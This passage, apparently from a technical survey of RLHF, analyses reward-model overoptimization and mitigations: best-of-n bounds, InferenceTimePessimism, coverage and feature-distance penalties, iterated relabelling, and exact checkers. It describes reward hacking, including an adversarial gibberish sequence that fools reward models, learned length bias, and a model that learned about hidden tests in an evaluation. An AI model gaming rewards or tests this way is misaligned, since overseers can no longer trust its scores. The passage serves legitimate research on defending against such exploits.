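Coverage matters because it limits how much an error can grow. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

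average error under π ≤ √(C · ε²)

This bound holds for every kind of error, shared or not, because it doesn't use an ensemble. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, so C is at most n and the average error is at most √(n · ε²). In the earlier example, a shared exploit added 2 points to 0.01 percent of responses, so ε² is 0.0004. The limit is 0.2 points for 100 draws and 2.2 for 12,500. It rises much faster with n than Afrin and Shihab's bound, but it requires no condition on the tails. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n does lose about this much as n grows.

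Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max{(r(x, y) − τ)/λ, 0}

where λ now sets the strength of a penalty on coverage and τ is a threshold. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N responses from the starting policy and score them.
2. Choose τ so that the multipliers max{(r − τ)/λ, 0} average 1 over these responses.
3. Go through a further set of responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. The first one accepted is the answer.

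The multiplier rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. In the earlier example, the shared exploit scores 2 points and an honest response scores 0.98. With λ = 0.1, the exploit's multiplier is about 11, so its frequency rises from 0.01 to 0.11 percent. A KL penalty with the same coefficient raised it to 73 percent, though the two coefficients are not on the same scale. Best-of-12,500 selected the exploit 71 percent of the time. InferenceTimePessimism keeps the exploit's frequency near 0.11 percent however many responses it draws.

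With a suitable λ, the expected quality of the answer falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C · ε²), where C is now the comparison policy's coverage. Huang and colleagues also prove that, apart from the constant, no method using only samples, their probabilities and their scores can do better in general. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards and, more importantly, a small ε². If the starting policy already produces many overrated responses, ε² is large and the guarantee is weak. Choosing the best λ also requires knowing ε², which no one can calculate from the scores.

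In their experiments, a small language model answered test questions, and four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters selected among up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 percent relative to the starting policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better. InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the twelve combinations of reward model and task, often by less than the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers report its results at the best λ but kept best-of-n at the full number of draws.

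### Gibberish and a mild preference for length

Every ensemble member might reward the gibberish from *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* and the extra length that annotators slightly preferred. The two exploits show where these methods work.

Feature distance should often detect the gibberish. Since the score is a weighted sum of features, a score far above those in the training data requires features of unusual size. One of Skywork's reward models scored the gibberish nearly twice as high as GPT-5's answers, so the gibberish probably had unusual features. But gibberish that scored only as well as a good answer could have ordinary features.

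Length is harder, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reward model has learned to add one point for each unit of extra length and one point for each unit of some feature of gibberish. Length varied widely in the training data, so M is 10,000 for length. The gibberish feature hardly appeared, so M is 1. With b = 3, ten units of each give:

| | Extra length | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Points added | 10 | 10 |
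| Uncertainty U | 0.3 | 30 |
| Points after the penalty | 9.7 | −20 |
| True benefit | 2 | 0 |

The uncertainty grows as summaries get longer, but only in proportion to the score, so the policy gains 0.97 points for every further unit, without limit. The distance measure may register extreme lengths without removing the incentive. More preference data would make this worse, because M would grow and the penalty would shrink. The data would help estimate more precisely what annotators prefer, and the "true reward" in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is the one that explains the annotators' choices, including their bias.

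A feature-distance penalty applies to errors far from the training data, whether they arise by chance or are found by optimizing against the reward model. The latter include errors that all members of an ensemble would share. The penalty needs only one reward model and one stored matrix. It fails on biases within the training data and on anything the features don't represent. For example, if a true claim and a false one produce the same features, they receive the same penalty.

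The coverage penalty is even more effective against gibberish. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by searching had a log-probability of about −1,340 and scored 1.9 points above the base. A policy that always wrote it would incur a KL penalty of about 1,340λ. If λ is 0.001, that is only 1.34 points, less than the exploit gains. The coverage penalty would be proportional to e^1,340, so no realistic λ would make the exploit worthwhile.

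Coverage limits the effect of length bias but doesn't remove it. Summaries longer than any the starting policy would write remain rare, but a shift within that policy's normal range incurs little penalty. If Eisenstein and colleagues' starting policy wrote lists about as often as they appeared in the preference data, lists later became roughly six times as common, well within the elevenfold limit of the earlier example.

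A coverage penalty therefore limits errors that training would otherwise exploit, whether they are shared across the ensemble or specific to one member, provided they were rare at the start. It does little about errors that were already common. It also restrains rare excellent answers as much as rare exploits. An answer that deserves its 2 points but appears once in 10,000 responses would also rise only to 0.11 percent. This is a serious drawback if training is meant to make a policy do things it could seldom do before.

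### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

After training, a developer can also have annotators compare pairs of the new policy's responses, then train a new reward model on those comparisons. Unlike retraining on attacks, this doesn't require the reward models to disagree. If every member of the ensemble has learned that longer is always better, annotators who see the very long summaries can correct that error.

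Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. At KL divergences above about 200 nats, the gold score became negative in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method the researchers tried.

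The two choices that made the most difference were training each reward model on the labels from all rounds, rather than on the latest labels or a sample, and restarting the policy from its original state each round. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Gao and colleagues' formula for retraining in stages assumes this kind of continuation, so it may be too optimistic.

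Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to the shrinking variety of the policy's responses. The way they collected labels may also have contributed. If 99 percent of a policy's responses contain an exploit, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs compare a response that contains it with one that doesn't, and the other pairs provide almost no information about how much worse the exploit makes a response. Pairing some of the new responses with ones from the starting policy, as Bukharin and colleagues did with their attacks, would avoid this problem.

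They also combined the reward models from successive rounds into an ensemble. With the 70-million-parameter models, the mean was no better than the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, the mean and WCO both improved substantially and came close to training on all the labels.

Relabelling works better against errors that the policy learns to exploit than against chance errors. An exploit that occurs in 0.01 percent of responses has only an 18 percent chance of appearing among 2,000 labelled responses. Once training has made it common, annotators see it immediately, but by then the policy has learned it, which is another reason to restart from the original policy. Each round also requires another set of labels and another full training run.

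The method doesn't correct errors that the annotators themselves make. If the reward model extrapolates a preference for length to extremely long answers, new labels can correct it, because annotators no longer find the extra words helpful. But the labels will confirm any mild preference for length that annotators have within the normal range. The experiment can't measure this failure because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

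### Checking answers exactly

For some tasks, a program can replace the annotator by comparing a final answer with a known solution, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof. Such a check doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so it can expose all four kinds of error in a reward model's scores, whether chance or sought, member-specific or shared. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, a program with the answer key would have selected a correct answer for 44 of the maths problems, compared with 13 for the best scoring rules.

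Checks against an answer key are mainly useful for training and for measuring when a policy starts to overoptimize, because someone who needs the answer is unlikely to have the key. Tests and proof checkers can also select answers to new problems. They usually take little compute, but someone has to write the tests or state the problem formally.

A check that lets some wrong answers through has a limit that extra draws can't overcome. Suppose it passes every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the policy is right with probability p. An answer that passes is then correct with probability

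p / (p + f(1 − p))

The generator in that audit was right 3 percent of the time. With p = 3 percent and f = 1 percent, this is 76 percent. On problems where p is 0.1 percent, it falls to 9 percent. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that one passes, but doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

Training against the check is riskier because the policy can learn which wrong answers pass, much as GPT-5.6 Sol learned about hidden tests in METR's evaluation. An incomplete test is then another proxy with errors the policy can exploit.

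A check also covers only the property it tests. Huang and colleagues point out that a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is correct. For open-ended writing, a program can usually check only a small part of what makes a response good. For example, it could compare the numbers in a news summary with those in the article, but a summary with no numbers would pass. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies had already learned to leave numbers out.
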